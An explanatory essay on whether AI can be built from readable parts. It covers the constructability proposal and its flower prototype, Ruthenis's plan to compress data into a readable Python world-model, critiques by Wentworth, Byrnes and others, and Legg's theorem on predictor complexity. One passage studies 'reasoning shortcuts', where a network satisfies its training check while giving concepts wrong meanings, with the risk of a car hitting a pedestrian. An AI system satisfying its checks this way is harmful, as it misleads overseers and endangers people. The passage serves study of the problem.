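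A common objection to such plans is the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that methods which exploit more computing power have in the long run beaten methods built on human knowledge. Segerie and Gédéon reply that the lesson favours computation and search, which their loop would use at scale, and does not require neural networks. This is a fair defence of the loop, but a weaker defence of a program that divides a flower into petals, leaves and stem because people divide it that way.

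### Stockfish and other precedents

Their best example of a readable program that kept improving is the chess engine Stockfish, which contained no deep learning before 2020. Its developers already worked by pull request, and an automatic system tested each proposed change. Between versions 1 and 10, its rating rose from 2748 to 3528 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A 780-point lead means that version 10 should score about 99% in a match against version 1. The program stayed at about 14,000 lines over that period.

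So a program can become far better than any human at a hard task without getting longer. But chess suits the method unusually well because its rules are short and exact, the program receives the position as symbols instead of pixels, and developers can test whether a change helps by running automatic games. Much of Stockfish's strength also comes from searching through millions of positions, which a short program can do. In 2020 its developers added a neural network to judge positions.

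Segerie and Gédéon also cite Eureka, a system in which a language model writes reward functions, the formulas that score a robot's behaviour during training. People once spent two hours writing such a formula for a backflip, but it produced a less elegant backflip than training from about 900 human judgements did. Eureka's formulas beat those of human experts and stay short, but the robot's policy, the function that chooses its actions, is still a neural network trained on the score. Segerie and Gédéon want the language model to write the policy too.

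### The flower recogniser

Segerie and Gédéon built a small prototype to test whether separate parts can combine into an image recogniser. It checks whether a photograph belongs to one class, usually daisies, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The program divides a flower into a head, a leaf and a stem, and the head into petals and a central disk. Each part has its own small network, and further small networks combine the results.

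| Part | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flower head, from petal and disk | 25 | 85% |
| Leaf | 960 | about 90% |
| Stem | 960 | about 90% |
| Whole flower, from head, leaf and stem | 25 | 76% |
| Ordinary network, for comparison | 1,000 | 92% |

Half of the test photographs showed the flower, so guessing would score 50%. The modular system was wrong three times as often as the ordinary network (24% against 8%), even though it was larger. The four modular parts in the table have 1,970 parameters in total, not counting the petal and disk detectors. The comparison is rough, since an earlier version of the post gave 79% and counted neurons instead of parameters.

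Part of the loss may come from compounding errors. If the head, leaf and stem detectors made independent mistakes at the rates in the table, all three would be right on only about 69% of photographs. The combining network can do better than that by relying on the most informative parts, but it cannot recover information the detectors don't pass on.

The modular design did have one clear advantage. Replacing the petal detector with another, trained from a different random start on slightly different data, caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. In ordinary neural networks, a layer from one training run usually doesn't work in a network from another. If modules are interchangeable, a reviewer can repair one without retraining the rest. This was an easy exchange, though, because both detectors had learned the same task from similar examples.

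The parts could also be inspected separately. On one photograph, the petal detector worked but the disk detector did not, an error that a pull request might fix. Such checks are necessary because good overall accuracy does not show that each module does what its name suggests. In the discussion of the project's funding request, *Investigating constructability as a safer approach to machine-learning*, Gédéon says that even a one-layer network can adapt to a module that has learned the wrong task. This happened in the prototype before she corrected it.

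People did much of the work that the plan gives to language models. The authors used Segment Anything, a large neural network that divides images into regions, to cut out pieces of the training photographs. The two language models they tried, Claude and LLaVA, were too unreliable at sorting the pieces into petals, disks, leaves and stems, so the authors sorted them by hand. Claude did better at proposing how objects divide into parts. For a temporary fence, it suggested looking for posted signs, which in turn consist of safety warnings and the construction company's details. But its list grew with each new photograph, and the authors had not yet tried having it tidy the list.

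The prototype leaves most of the proposal untested. It recognises one kind of object, while ImageNet's standard test has 1,000. All its detectors are neural networks, so the experiment doesn't test whether plain code could recognise a petal. The automatic pull-request loop was still a plan. A commenter on *Constructability* suggested text as a better test, which would mean trying to rebuild one of the tiny language models that write children's stories, then changing the code to guarantee something about how parents and children behave in the stories.

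### Coding ability since 2024

When Segerie and Gédéon published their proposal, the coding agent Devin was a month old. Language models have since become much better at writing code that a project would accept. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Devin's maker, Cognition, measures this ability directly. More than 20 maintainers, who decide which changes enter an open-source project, wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the criteria a change must meet for them to merge it. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and other solutions earn credit for each further criterion they meet.

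When the benchmark came out in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%. Two weeks later, Anthropic published a comparison in which its new Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Since no solution can score above 100%, Fable must have met all the essential criteria in at least 49% of its attempts.

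Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the first version of the benchmark earlier in 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored only 5.7%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Scores on different versions are not comparable, but the newest version is harder. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, on which Opus 5.5 scored 54.6%.

The work has also become cheap. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 costs an average of $6.72 per task at a setting slightly below its best. LanguageTool, a grammar checker that Segerie and Gédéon cite as a useful program in plain code, has had about 75,000 changes since 2003. At that price, as many attempts would cost about half a million dollars. The labour argument of 2024 therefore looks much stronger than it did.

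Cognition finds that models still have trouble inferring what a user wants, respecting unstated constraints and anticipating the long-term consequences of a change. For example, a model may fix a bug where the user reported it but miss the same bug in a neighbouring part of the program. Flint's factorisation needs these skills, and lacking them would do more harm over thousands of successive changes to a program than in a single change.

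Human reviewers also miss problems. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, and Cognition's checks often turned up subtle problems in the original changes, including a security hole that an AI agent found. An audit to certify a whole AI system would need to be stricter than ordinary open-source review.

Most importantly, FrontierCode contains only tasks that programmers already know how to solve in code. Segerie and Gédéon need code for tasks such as recognising a petal, for which nobody has written code that works as well as a trained network. Faster and cheaper programming makes it practical to look for such code, but a high score on FrontierCode is little evidence that it exists.

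### Attempts to continue the work

Segerie and Gédéon asked for money on Manifund, a fundraising website, for one or two months of further experiments. They planned to recognise five randomly chosen ImageNet classes, replace more of the small networks with plain code, build a readable language model for code and try out the pull-request loop. The request failed, and the page now shows no money raised. Gédéon released the prototype's code and data, and he and Segerie presented the idea in the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, an online series. There appear to be no results from the planned experiments.

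One commenter on the funding page offered to contribute but thought the project would most likely fail. The commenter had little hope for AI written entirely in plain code, and more hope for replacing one large model with several smaller ones that perform nearly as well. Both Gédéon and the commenter expected the first divisions to lose the most accuracy, and the later conversion of small networks into code to lose less. The flower recogniser fits this expectation because it fell 16 points behind while every detector was still a network.

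Others have independently run similar experiments. One developer has used two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to improve an image recogniser for a small version of ImageNet step by step. The recogniser itself contains no neural network.

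## The view that a learner should output the shortest readable model of the world

Mayer would write the learner by hand and accept that the world-model it builds is unreadable by default. Thane Ruthenis, another AI safety researcher, proposes the reverse in *Research Agenda* (2025), which opens a series of posts called *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*. The learner may work in any way, but it must output a world-model in a language that people read, such as Python. To get one, Ruthenis would compress a very large and varied dataset into the shortest program that reproduces it.

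The world model would have no goals and would not choose actions, so it would not be an agent. Ruthenis doubts that researchers will learn to align powerful agents in time, and wants a helpful tool that is not an agent. People would study the model to discover things nobody knows yet, such as how to raise adult intelligence or how to interpret any neural network. Ruthenis compares this to the hard but familiar work of understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

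One commenter doubted that a model without goals could be good enough. The commenter argued that there is endless detail to learn about something like the wrinkles in shirts, and that only an agent with goals has a reason to study one question instead of another. Ruthenis replied that people can supply the goals by choosing the dataset and by combining concepts the model already contains, much as anyone can imagine a triangular light bulb without having stored the idea.

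### From chunks to short descriptions

The argument starts from how people think. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, but they understand complicated subjects by splitting them into chunks, such as a body into organs, tissues and cells. They also reason from the whole to its parts. For example, to predict how a recession will affect one company, an economist can model the economy roughly and then work out the effect on that company alone.

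Ruthenis infers that the world can be described in "locally simple" steps, each of which fits in working memory once the reader knows the earlier ones. This inference relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis. Ruthenis wrote in an earlier post, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, that efficient abstractions are largely features of the world and not of the mind that uses them. Different AI systems should therefore arrive at similar concepts, and those concepts should make sense to people.

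In the formal version, the parts of a system are independent once its high-level state is known. For example, the sales of the shops in a town rise and fall together. If only the state of the local economy links them, someone who already knows that state can learn nothing more about one shop's sales from another's. "The local economy" is then a natural abstraction over the shops, because it contains the information they share.

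Short descriptions use the same structure because they avoid storing anything twice. Suppose ten shops each send a 25-bit report, and 20 of those bits repeat the state of the local economy. Storing the reports separately takes 250 bits. Storing the shared 20 bits once, plus the 5 remaining bits from each shop, takes 20 + 10 × 5 = 70 bits. If several towns share a national economy, storing its state once saves bits in the same way, one level up. Ruthenis concludes that a good enough compressor would have to discover the abstractions, and that its output would have the same layers as human knowledge.

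Another commenter objected that in most fields, experts can't read their own world-models. Fluent speakers follow grammatical rules they can't state, and good scientists can't fully explain their taste in research problems. The commenter argued that science looks readable because many people build it together, and they can pass on only what they can explain. Ruthenis replied that people can still retrieve and reason with an enormous number of concepts, and that having the same access to a superhuman model's concepts would reveal a great deal. The commenter agreed but guessed, with huge uncertainty, that a readable model from a future GPT-10 would be only about as useful as GPT-6.

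### Counting the bits

A two-part description consists of a program that predicts the data and a list of corrections wherever the program is wrong:

total length = bits for the program + bits for the corrections

This is the general objective L(f) + λC(f), where the loss is the length of the corrections, the complexity penalty is the length of the program, and λ is 1 because both are measured in bits.

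Listing the states of 1,000 numbered lamps, each on or off, takes 1,000 bits. If a lamp is on when its number leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 7, with ten exceptions, a description can be much shorter. In Python the rule is `n%7==3`, which has six characters and takes about 50 bits. Ten bits can identify any one lamp, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the exceptions take about 100 bits and the whole description about 150. A neural network with 200 eight-bit weights takes 1,600 bits even if it makes no mistakes, which is more than the plain list.

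Ruthenis therefore expects that the shortest program will not be a neural network. Python can easily express a network as a series of multiplications and additions, but the program must also spell out every weight.

The result can change when there is more data and no neat rule. Suppose there are 100,000 facts, each of which depends on many weak clues. The best readable program is still a 50-bit rule, and it is wrong on 1% of the facts, while the 200-weight network is wrong on only 0.1%. Each exception now takes about 17 bits to record, because there are more positions to choose from.

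| Data | Description | Program | Corrections | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 facts | Plain list | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 facts | Rule | 50 | 10 × 10 = 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 facts | Network | 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 |
| 100,000 facts | Plain list | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 facts | Rule | 50 | 1,000 × 17 = 17,000 | 17,050 |
| 100,000 facts | Network | 1,600 | 100 × 17 = 1,700 | 3,300 |

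If the network is the shortest description available, the search returns a few clear lines of Python followed by 200 weights that a reader can't interpret. The weights add the same length to the program however many facts they help predict, so that length matters least on a very large dataset, which the plan requires.

An eight-bit weight takes as many bits as one character of code, so a readable program is shorter than an equally accurate network if it has fewer characters than the network has weights. A billion weights take as many bits as 25 million lines of 40 characters, which leaves plenty of room for a program to be shorter than a large network. But someone has to show that such a program exists. Ruthenis says that a network can't be the shortest description if the world has the structure described above, so the length of the weights is not separate evidence for that structure.

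A compressor can also use a network without storing its weights, if the compressed file contains a short program that trains the network while unpacking the data. The network predicts each item from the earlier ones, the file supplies any correction, and the network trains on the right answer before it predicts the next item. Only the training code and the corrections take up space. The code could be readable, but everything the system learned about the world would be in weights that appear only when the program runs. A penalty on stored parameters doesn't exclude this method. To be the shortest option, a readable world-model would have to be shorter than the training code and corrections together.

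### Whether the shortest program is readable

Python may be a poor language for describing the world, in which case the shortest program might start by defining a better one. Ruthenis expects people to be able to learn that language, because the shortest way to define it would be a chain of locally simple steps. A reader could pick any part of the model, trace its terms back to plain Python, and then work forward, learning each new term in turn.

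Ruthenis also argues that readability should add only a fixed amount to the model's length, because any general-purpose programming language can run programs from any other through an interpreter whose length doesn't depend on the program. But this also limits how much choosing Python can achieve. A program in an unreadable language becomes longer in Python by at most the length of the interpreter, which could be negligible next to a model of the whole world.

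One commenter found it hard to imagine a language in which everything compressible is also readable, since some Python programs are very hard to understand and the shorter ones are sometimes harder. Ruthenis agreed that the plan partly relies on the world not requiring such programs. Ruthenis also expects some "code golf", squeezing a program into as few characters as possible, and hopes that practical adjustments can reduce it. Another commenter doubted that a model could be both powerful and easy to interpret, citing a theorem by Shane Legg that more capable predictors must be more complex.

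A readable description could also be at the wrong level of abstraction. If the basic laws of physics and the initial state of the universe are simple, they are enough to regenerate all of history, and the shortest description of that history need not mention dogs or companies. Ruthenis, who had offered between $5 and $100 for flaws in the plan, provisionally valued this one at $20. He replied that a computer can store the initial state only to limited precision, while later events depend on ever finer details of it. Describing later structures might be the shortest way to specify those details. Ruthenis called this reasoning "pretty raw".

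### Three unsolved parts

Ruthenis divides the compression task into learning abstractions, recognising them when the data shift, and assembling the datasets to learn them from. The 2025 posts report much more progress on learning abstractions than on the other two.

*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (2025) gives a procedure for learning abstractions from a fixed set of variables. For every group of variables, the procedure collects the information that all members share, removes whatever a larger group also shares, and deletes the groups with nothing left. The remaining information forms a hierarchy. In a toy shop's catalogue, the top level is what all products have in common, the next level is what makes some of them toys, and the level below that is what makes some toys cars and others construction sets. A LEGO car belongs to both of these last categories. Thirty variables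 form more than a billion groups, so Ruthenis accepts that a practical version would need shortcuts.

Exclusive-or causes a deeper problem. The exclusive-or of two random bits is a fact about the pair that neither bit reveals alone. Ruthenis wants separate variables for such joint facts because many abstractions depend on them. For example, no single atom shows that it belongs to a dog, while a large enough arrangement of atoms, such as a paw or a strand of DNA, does. But storing the exclusive-or next to the two bits takes three bits to record two bits of information. The procedure then no longer produces the shortest description, even though shortness was the reason to expect a readable result. *Part 1* calls this an "unsolved fatal problem/small inconvenience" and suggests that the joint fact may be information about what kind of system the bits belong to, rather than a repetition of them.

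A commenter on *Part 1* objected more generally that no algorithm can find the shortest description of arbitrary data. Ruthenis replied that data from our world have a special structure that a search could exploit. This is a reasonable answer to the theorem, but a practical search will still usually return a short description that isn't the shortest. The argument for readability applies to the shortest one, and a slightly longer program might be organised quite differently.

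The procedure also assumes that each variable always plays the same role, which is rarely true of real data. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* (2025) illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. One pattern, the glider, remains the same object as it moves diagonally across the grid, but the cells that make it up keep changing, so it can't be a summary of any fixed set of cells. Conversely, the same part of a newspaper's front page is about different things on different days.

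Ruthenis calls the missing ability "truesight". The learner would try different transformations of the data until a familiar pattern appeared, starting with those most likely to work. If it had already found a dog, for instance, it would expect an owner nearby. Image-recognition networks do a simple version of this when they apply the same detector at every position in a picture. A commenter suggested working out the transformation from conspicuous features instead of searching for it. In a world with one glider, for example, a learner could begin with the cells that changed. In September 2025, Ruthenis had a conceptual account of truesight but had not formalised it.

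These two abilities depend on each other, because the learner needs many aligned examples to learn what a glider is, but must already recognise a glider to align them. Ruthenis (2025), in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*, describes the remaining task as finding suitable examples before the learner knows what they are examples of. The learner could look only at a small corner of the grid during the first few steps to find gliders, or follow one particle instead of watching one point in space to study fluids. Ruthenis has no general method for making such choices and calls the post "little more than a stub".

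A commenter on the same post thought the approach was too indirect. The commenter argued that someone who wants to raise human intelligence should first spend one to six months studying its genetics, using textbooks written for learners instead of a model chosen for its shortness. Ruthenis answered that general methods often beat specialised ones, as language models did in language processing. That example supports general learning methods, but the language models themselves are unreadable.

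### Learning by symbols and producing symbols

Earlier researchers also tried to build AI out of readable symbols, but neural networks overtook their approach. Ruthenis thinks they may have been right to aim for a readable model but were wrong about how to find one. Even if the final answer is a neat program, the efficient way to find it need not involve a series of steadily better programs. Researchers who start with symbolic structures and keep changing them to make the search easier end up with something close to a neural network.

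Exclusive-or is a small example of the difference. Greedy search misses the right tree, but a network can learn the function by gradient descent, and someone could then write out its four answers as a tree. This search would reach a readable result through unreadable intermediate steps, so the restriction to F would apply only to the function the method returns.

The last step is trivial for exclusive-or, which has only four inputs to check, but it is most of the problem for a model of the world. Ruthenis argues that large language models already contain roughly the right structure and that translating it into a programming language should add only a fixed amount of computation. However, the fixed length of an interpreter doesn't support this, because an interpreter can run an unreadable program without making it clearer. Finding a readable equivalent is a separate search, and the argument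 about interpreters doesn't show that it would be quick.

One commenter, who works on the theory of program induction (the automatic inference of programs from data), said that the plan needs "a major revolution in or even a complete solution to program induction". Ruthenis replied that a problem can look impossible from one field and manageable from another, just as travelling at 120 km/h would have seemed to need a revolution in horse breeding before cars existed. The commenter accepted that this can happen but asked what the new approach was, noting that researchers in program induction have used neural networks for years and have proposed layered concepts for decades. Ruthenis offered to answer privately, and has said elsewhere in the discussion that detailed designs for powerful compressors would be too dangerous to publish. Without a public answer, outsiders can't judge whether Ruthenis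 has a good reply.

Existing systems that learn readable world-models work on a much smaller scale. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) infers a program that models an environment with random events, using a single episode of unguided exploration. The paper describes most earlier work as limited to largely predictable environments with simple mechanics, plenty of data and human guidance. In other tests published in 2025, language models trained to write short programs that reproduce a given sequence beat older compression methods on artificial data but did very poorly on real data. Language models have since become much better at programming, so those scores are probably out of date. Still, the agenda's example dataset is the Pile, a huge and varied collection of text used to train language models, and it is far harder to compress into a readable program than the workings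 of one small environment.

In September 2025 Ruthenis hoped the whole project would take three to five years. A later update divides it into five steps: define a well-structured world-model mathematically, find an algorithm that produces one from data, guarantee the algorithm is safe, make it fast enough to run, and write the code. Ruthenis was still working on the definition, probably the hardest step, and gave a 50% chance of having the necessary theory by the end of 2027 and 80% by the end of 2028.

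Ruthenis expects AI to speed up the mathematics and do the coding almost instantly. The plan could still fail at making the algorithm fast enough, because that step might need an insight as big as deep learning. Ruthenis compares that possibility to trying to build powerful AI without knowing that calculus exists.

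## The view that opacity comes from the task and not from the form of the model

All the proposals so far rely on the form of the model. Rudin wants short rule lists, Segerie and Gédéon want code that reviewers can audit, and Ruthenis wants a world-model in Python. Other researchers think form matters much less. In their view, a trained network is hard to read because it contains a great deal of knowledge about a complicated world, and a diagram or program with the same knowledge would be about as hard to read.

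### Diagrams without labels

A causal diagram shows which things affect which. In a well-known example in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that the diagram seems clear mostly because of its labels, which the calculations never use. A computer would get the same results if the five nodes had random strings for names. With other labels, the same diagram could describe sleep. The season affects room temperature and exercise, both of these affect how well someone sleeps, and sleep affects the next day's work.

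If a computer learned such a diagram from data, the nodes would have no labels. Someone would have to work out what each node stands for, as researchers now do for neurons in a network. John Wentworth, whose work on natural abstractions Ruthenis builds on, sees interpretability as this matching of internal parts to things in the world. A node named "tree" needs the same checks as a neuron that seems to respond to trees, and people may skip them because of the name. Wentworth suggests that it may even be lucky that deep learning succeeded, because nobody looks at a list of unlabelled weights and thinks they understand it.

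The diagram still carries some information without its labels. If the season has four values and each of the other nodes has two, there are 64 combinations, and a full table of their probabilities needs 63 independent numbers. The diagram needs only 17, because no node depends directly on more than two others. A reader can also see that the last node depends on the rest only through the fourth. One commenter argued that finding this much structure inside a neural network would be a big advance, and that people who use diagrams get it automatically. Wentworth partly agreed.

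Labels can be misleading even when a person chose them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews systems in which a neural network turns an image into named concepts and a written rule turns the concepts into a decision. Its example is a car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". If training checks only whether the car stops when it should, the network can pass while using the concepts wrongly, for instance by outputting `red_light` for pedestrians as well as red lights. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

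A network can get every decision right while giving the concepts the wrong meanings. An image can show a pedestrian, a red light, both or neither, and the car stops if the network outputs either concept or both. If the image shows neither, the network must output neither concept. In each of the other three cases, three outputs make the car stop. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get every decision right, and only one of them gives both concepts their ordinary meaning.

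The error matters when the rule changes. Suppose a new rule lets the car drive on in an emergency if there is no pedestrian. A network that outputs only `red_light` when it sees a pedestrian would let the car hit that pedestrian. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would not help, because it would apply only to images for which the network outputs `pedestrian`. Training the network on images with labels for each concept can prevent this, but such labels are expensive and usually unavailable. According to Marconato and colleagues, finding an effective remedy that needs few of these labels is an open problem.

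These shortcuts support Wentworth's point that a readable rule doesn't guarantee meaningful symbols. Still, the car example uses only two concepts, and a person can test both with a few photographs, whereas a single weight in an ordinary network has no intended meaning to test.

A researcher in probabilistic programming, where people write models as programs that include random choices, replied to Wentworth that designers can choose a class of models whose parts have meaning from the start. In one such class, programs generate handwritten characters from pen strokes. The researcher's much larger examples were the game engine Unity, which models physical objects, Pixar's RenderMan, which models light, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics worldwide. These may be too complex for any one person to understand fully, but people can read and improve their parts. The researcher hoped that language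 models could supply informative names when a computer writes the program.

But people wrote these simulators, and they already knew the general laws of the subjects they were simulating. RenderMan, for example, contains a model of how light behaves, but artists have to supply the shape and colour of each dog in a film. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, accepts that the handwriting programs are readable. He doubts that a generated model of the whole world, which might be a billion times more complicated, would be readable too. It would have to cover everything from the colour of tyres to when a mathematician should try a particular inequality, and nobody knows how to name all of a great physicist's hunches in English.

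Wentworth later extended his argument to large programs written by people. The variables in these programs also drift from what their names suggest, and many ordinary bugs are examples of this mismatch. But he accepted that the problem is much worse in a generated system of the same size. Another commenter pointed out that this concession makes it hard to argue that deep learning is at least as interpretable as the alternatives.

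Byrnes also thinks Wentworth's title is too strong. He suggests comparing how many unlabelled parameters two methods need for the same job. A model with 5 is clearly easier to understand than one with 5,000, but if one has a trillion and the other a quadrillion, people can't understand either. A commenter replied that flexible probabilistic models will generally need about as many parameters as neural networks. The commenter expected exceptions where people already understand the process well, as in physics, and where the data are so noisy that a simple model captures all there is to learn. Rudin's re-arrest data are a good example of such noisy data.

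### Readable learners with unreadable contents

Byrnes makes his main argument in a comment on Cole Wyeth's essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025). He argues that the source code of an intelligent system must either state facts, such as that tyres are usually black, or define an algorithm that learns them. In the first case, programmers would have to write a vast number of facts by hand, which Byrnes considers unrealistic, and the code would be horribly complicated anyway. In the second case, the learning algorithm may be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, and GPT-3 is still a black box.

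Byrnes raised a similar point with Flint, who wants engineers to design AI instead of searching for it. Byrnes said that an AI with a beautiful design would become more like a black box as soon as it had read a book. Flint accepted this but replied that people should at least design the basic architecture, which would very probably use search inside.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, make the same distinction. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students understand those lines. But nobody can say how the trained network, with its millions of weights, tells a cat from a dog.

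On this view, whether a system can be simple enough to understand depends on its task. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and any small set leaves out a lot that would improve play. Everyday knowledge is even less regular. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No general principle yields these facts, so a system has to store them. People can recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object. If a program used just 1,000 characters to describe each one, the descriptions would fill 750,000 lines of 40 characters.

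Lillicrap and Kording also reject a common reason for hoping that a short description exists. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past. Each cell in a brain may be unique, with a memory that goes back to birth. This counts against Ruthenis's expectation that a few high-level variables will summarise most systems, but doesn't refute it, because Ruthenis allows for many layers of such variables. Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may yet find a language in which people could write a good image recogniser directly.

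Recent work on learning rules shows that a learner and what it learns can differ greatly in how readable they are. Neural networks are normally trained with backpropagation, which calculates the gradient by passing error information back through every layer. In *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026) look for simpler rules that use mostly local information. They give each layer its own loss, which is a weighted sum of terms. Each term multiplies at most four quantities, such as the layer's inputs, weights and outputs, and in their main experiment it can also use quantities from the next layer. For a network with three layers, this gives 88 possible terms. An outer loop trains new networks with the current rule, measures how well they perform, and adjusts how much each term counts. Most terms end up with little influence.

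For a network that sorts images into five classes, the loss for the last layer consists mainly of two terms:

−0.0250 (ŷ · W₃y₂) − 0.0188 (ŷ · y₃)

Here y₂ is the layer's input, W₃ its weights and y₃ its output. The list ŷ has a 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Each term picks out the score for the right class, before and after a final rescaling. Lowering the loss therefore raises that score.

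The main terms of the learning rule for all three layers fit on a few lines. Perin and colleagues show the network's 784 weights only as images and don't say what each one does. So even a tiny network with a readable learning rule can have unreadable weights. The rule isn't completely clear either, because Perin and colleagues can only suggest that some terms in the first layer's loss replace the error information that backpropagation would have supplied.

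The rule also works fairly well. The search found it using the digits 0 to 4, and new networks then used it to learn the digits 5 to 9 from a single row of pixels per image. These networks were right 67% of the time, compared with 71% for backpropagation and 63% for backpropagation with the first layer left at its random starting weights. The rule did worse in a network of a different size.

Finkelstein and Brum (2026), in *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules*, search for formulas that update a network's weights. They build candidates from standard operations and from quantities that existing methods already use, such as the gradient and its running average. In 25 of 30 small tests, the search found a formula that beat the best standard method, even after they tuned the standard methods' settings. They scored each formula on the same test used to select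 it, so this is weak evidence that any one formula is better in general. The results do suggest that learning rules can be readable without losing much accuracy, but Byrnes already grants that, and the weights these formulas produce are still ordinary network weights.

In a discussion with Mayer, who would write the learner by hand, Byrnes compared two hypothetical image classifiers. One is a network with 100 million weights, and the other is a program with 5 million lines of Python and a million meaningless variable names. He thinks the program is only slightly easier to understand.

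Mayer objected that some programs are far clearer than the networks that do the same job. Networks have learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2, by a roundabout method based on waves, while in Python the task takes one short line. Byrnes answered that this line contains no unlabelled parameters, whereas any system that handles real-world tasks will have a huge number of them. Mayer also thought that an image classifier less accurate than a network might take only hundreds of lines. Byrnes said this was certainly wrong, because people easily recognise tens of thousands of kinds of object.

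Mayer's more general answer is that code has a discrete structure, so people can prove things about it more easily than about a network and can rewrite it to be clearer without changing what it does. Mayer thinks even learning that "entity 92852384 implies entity 8593483" would be progress, because researchers don't yet understand the internal structure of networks that well. Byrnes expects rewriting to make an extremely inscrutable program less so, but still inscrutable, and he doubts that Mayer's proposed restrictions on the world-model would make a system safe.

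The figures in Byrnes's comparison are invented, but they help show what the disagreement depends on. If it took an hour to work out what each variable means, a million variables would take about 500 years of work. That is far less than the 600,000 years that Segerie and Gédéon estimate for Google's code, and AI could do much of it. The harder question is whether each variable has a meaning that anyone could state. If so, the program is much easier to understand than the network, but if the variables are only the network's weights under other names, Byrnes is right that little has changed.

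### Legg's theorem

These arguments make it plausible that a powerful model must be complicated, but they don't prove it. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved a related theorem about predictors, which are programs that read the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next bit. A predictor has unlimited time, memory and data, and it learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity K of a sequence or a predictor is the length, in bits, of the shortest program for it.

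The theorem applies to every predictor p that a computer can run:

if p learns every sequence ω with K(ω) ≤ n, then K(p) > n − c

The constant c is the same for all p and n. The proof builds a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what p predicts. For example, p might predict whichever bit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie.

| Bits so far | Prediction | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
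| None | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

This predictor is wrong every time, although the sequence just alternates between 1 and 0. Every computable predictor p has a sequence that it always gets wrong. A program for that sequence needs only a copy of p and instructions that run p and flip each prediction. The sequence is therefore at most c bits more complex than p, where c is the length of the instructions.

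If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, its opposing sequence must be more complex than n, because p never learns that sequence. The complexity of p must then be more than n − c. If the instructions take 200 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must be longer than 999,800 bits.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an opposing sequence in 1963 to argue that no computable method can eventually detect every computable pattern, as Sterkenburg (2026) describes in *Solomonoff induction*. Legg later added the measure of complexity. The limit doesn't apply to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that combines the predictions of all possible programs. It has a short definition and learns every computable sequence, but no computer can run it.

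Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough. Some programs of up to n bits produce an endless sequence, while others stop or get stuck. The predictor stores how many produce an endless sequence, which takes about n bits. It runs all the programs side by side until that many have produced enough output, then copies one that matches the data so far. The predictor is very complex by Legg's measure, but its structure is easy to explain because it consists of a simple procedure and one enormous number, which no general method can calculate.

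### What the theorem rules out

The theorem rules out a short, computable program that learns every sequence up to a high complexity, but a short program can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that looks for repetition can learn any repeating sequence, even if the repeated block is a million random bits.

A short program can even learn every sequence that anyone could compute in practice. Legg describes one predictor that learns any sequence for which some program computes the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. For the 300th bit, the limit is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, far more than any real computer could take.

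That short predictor is useless in practice because it tries every program of up to n bits and runs each for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. Legg notes that a similar limit holds if the measure of complexity includes running time. A predictor that is both short and fast must fail on some sequence that a slightly longer and slower program can generate. This version is more relevant to real AI, but it still concerns learning every sequence up to some level of complexity, including one designed to defeat the predictor. A useful system needs to predict only the kinds of sequence it encounters in its work.

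Legg also proved that in any consistent system of axioms that can express such claims, there is a complexity beyond which nobody can prove that a particular program learns all sequences up to that complexity. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for one and print the predictor it describes. The predictor would then have a short description, which contradicts the first theorem. Legg estimates that the limit is around 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of code. People can still prove narrower facts about long programs, such as that a sorting program works on lists of any length.

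Wyeth uses Legg's theorem to question whether an elegant algorithm for intelligence would be safe. He thinks a fairly short one probably exists, but it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. Transformers have a fairly simple training algorithm, but people care about the trained model, which is highly complicated and can learn new patterns from the text it is given. Wyeth calls the essay "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification".

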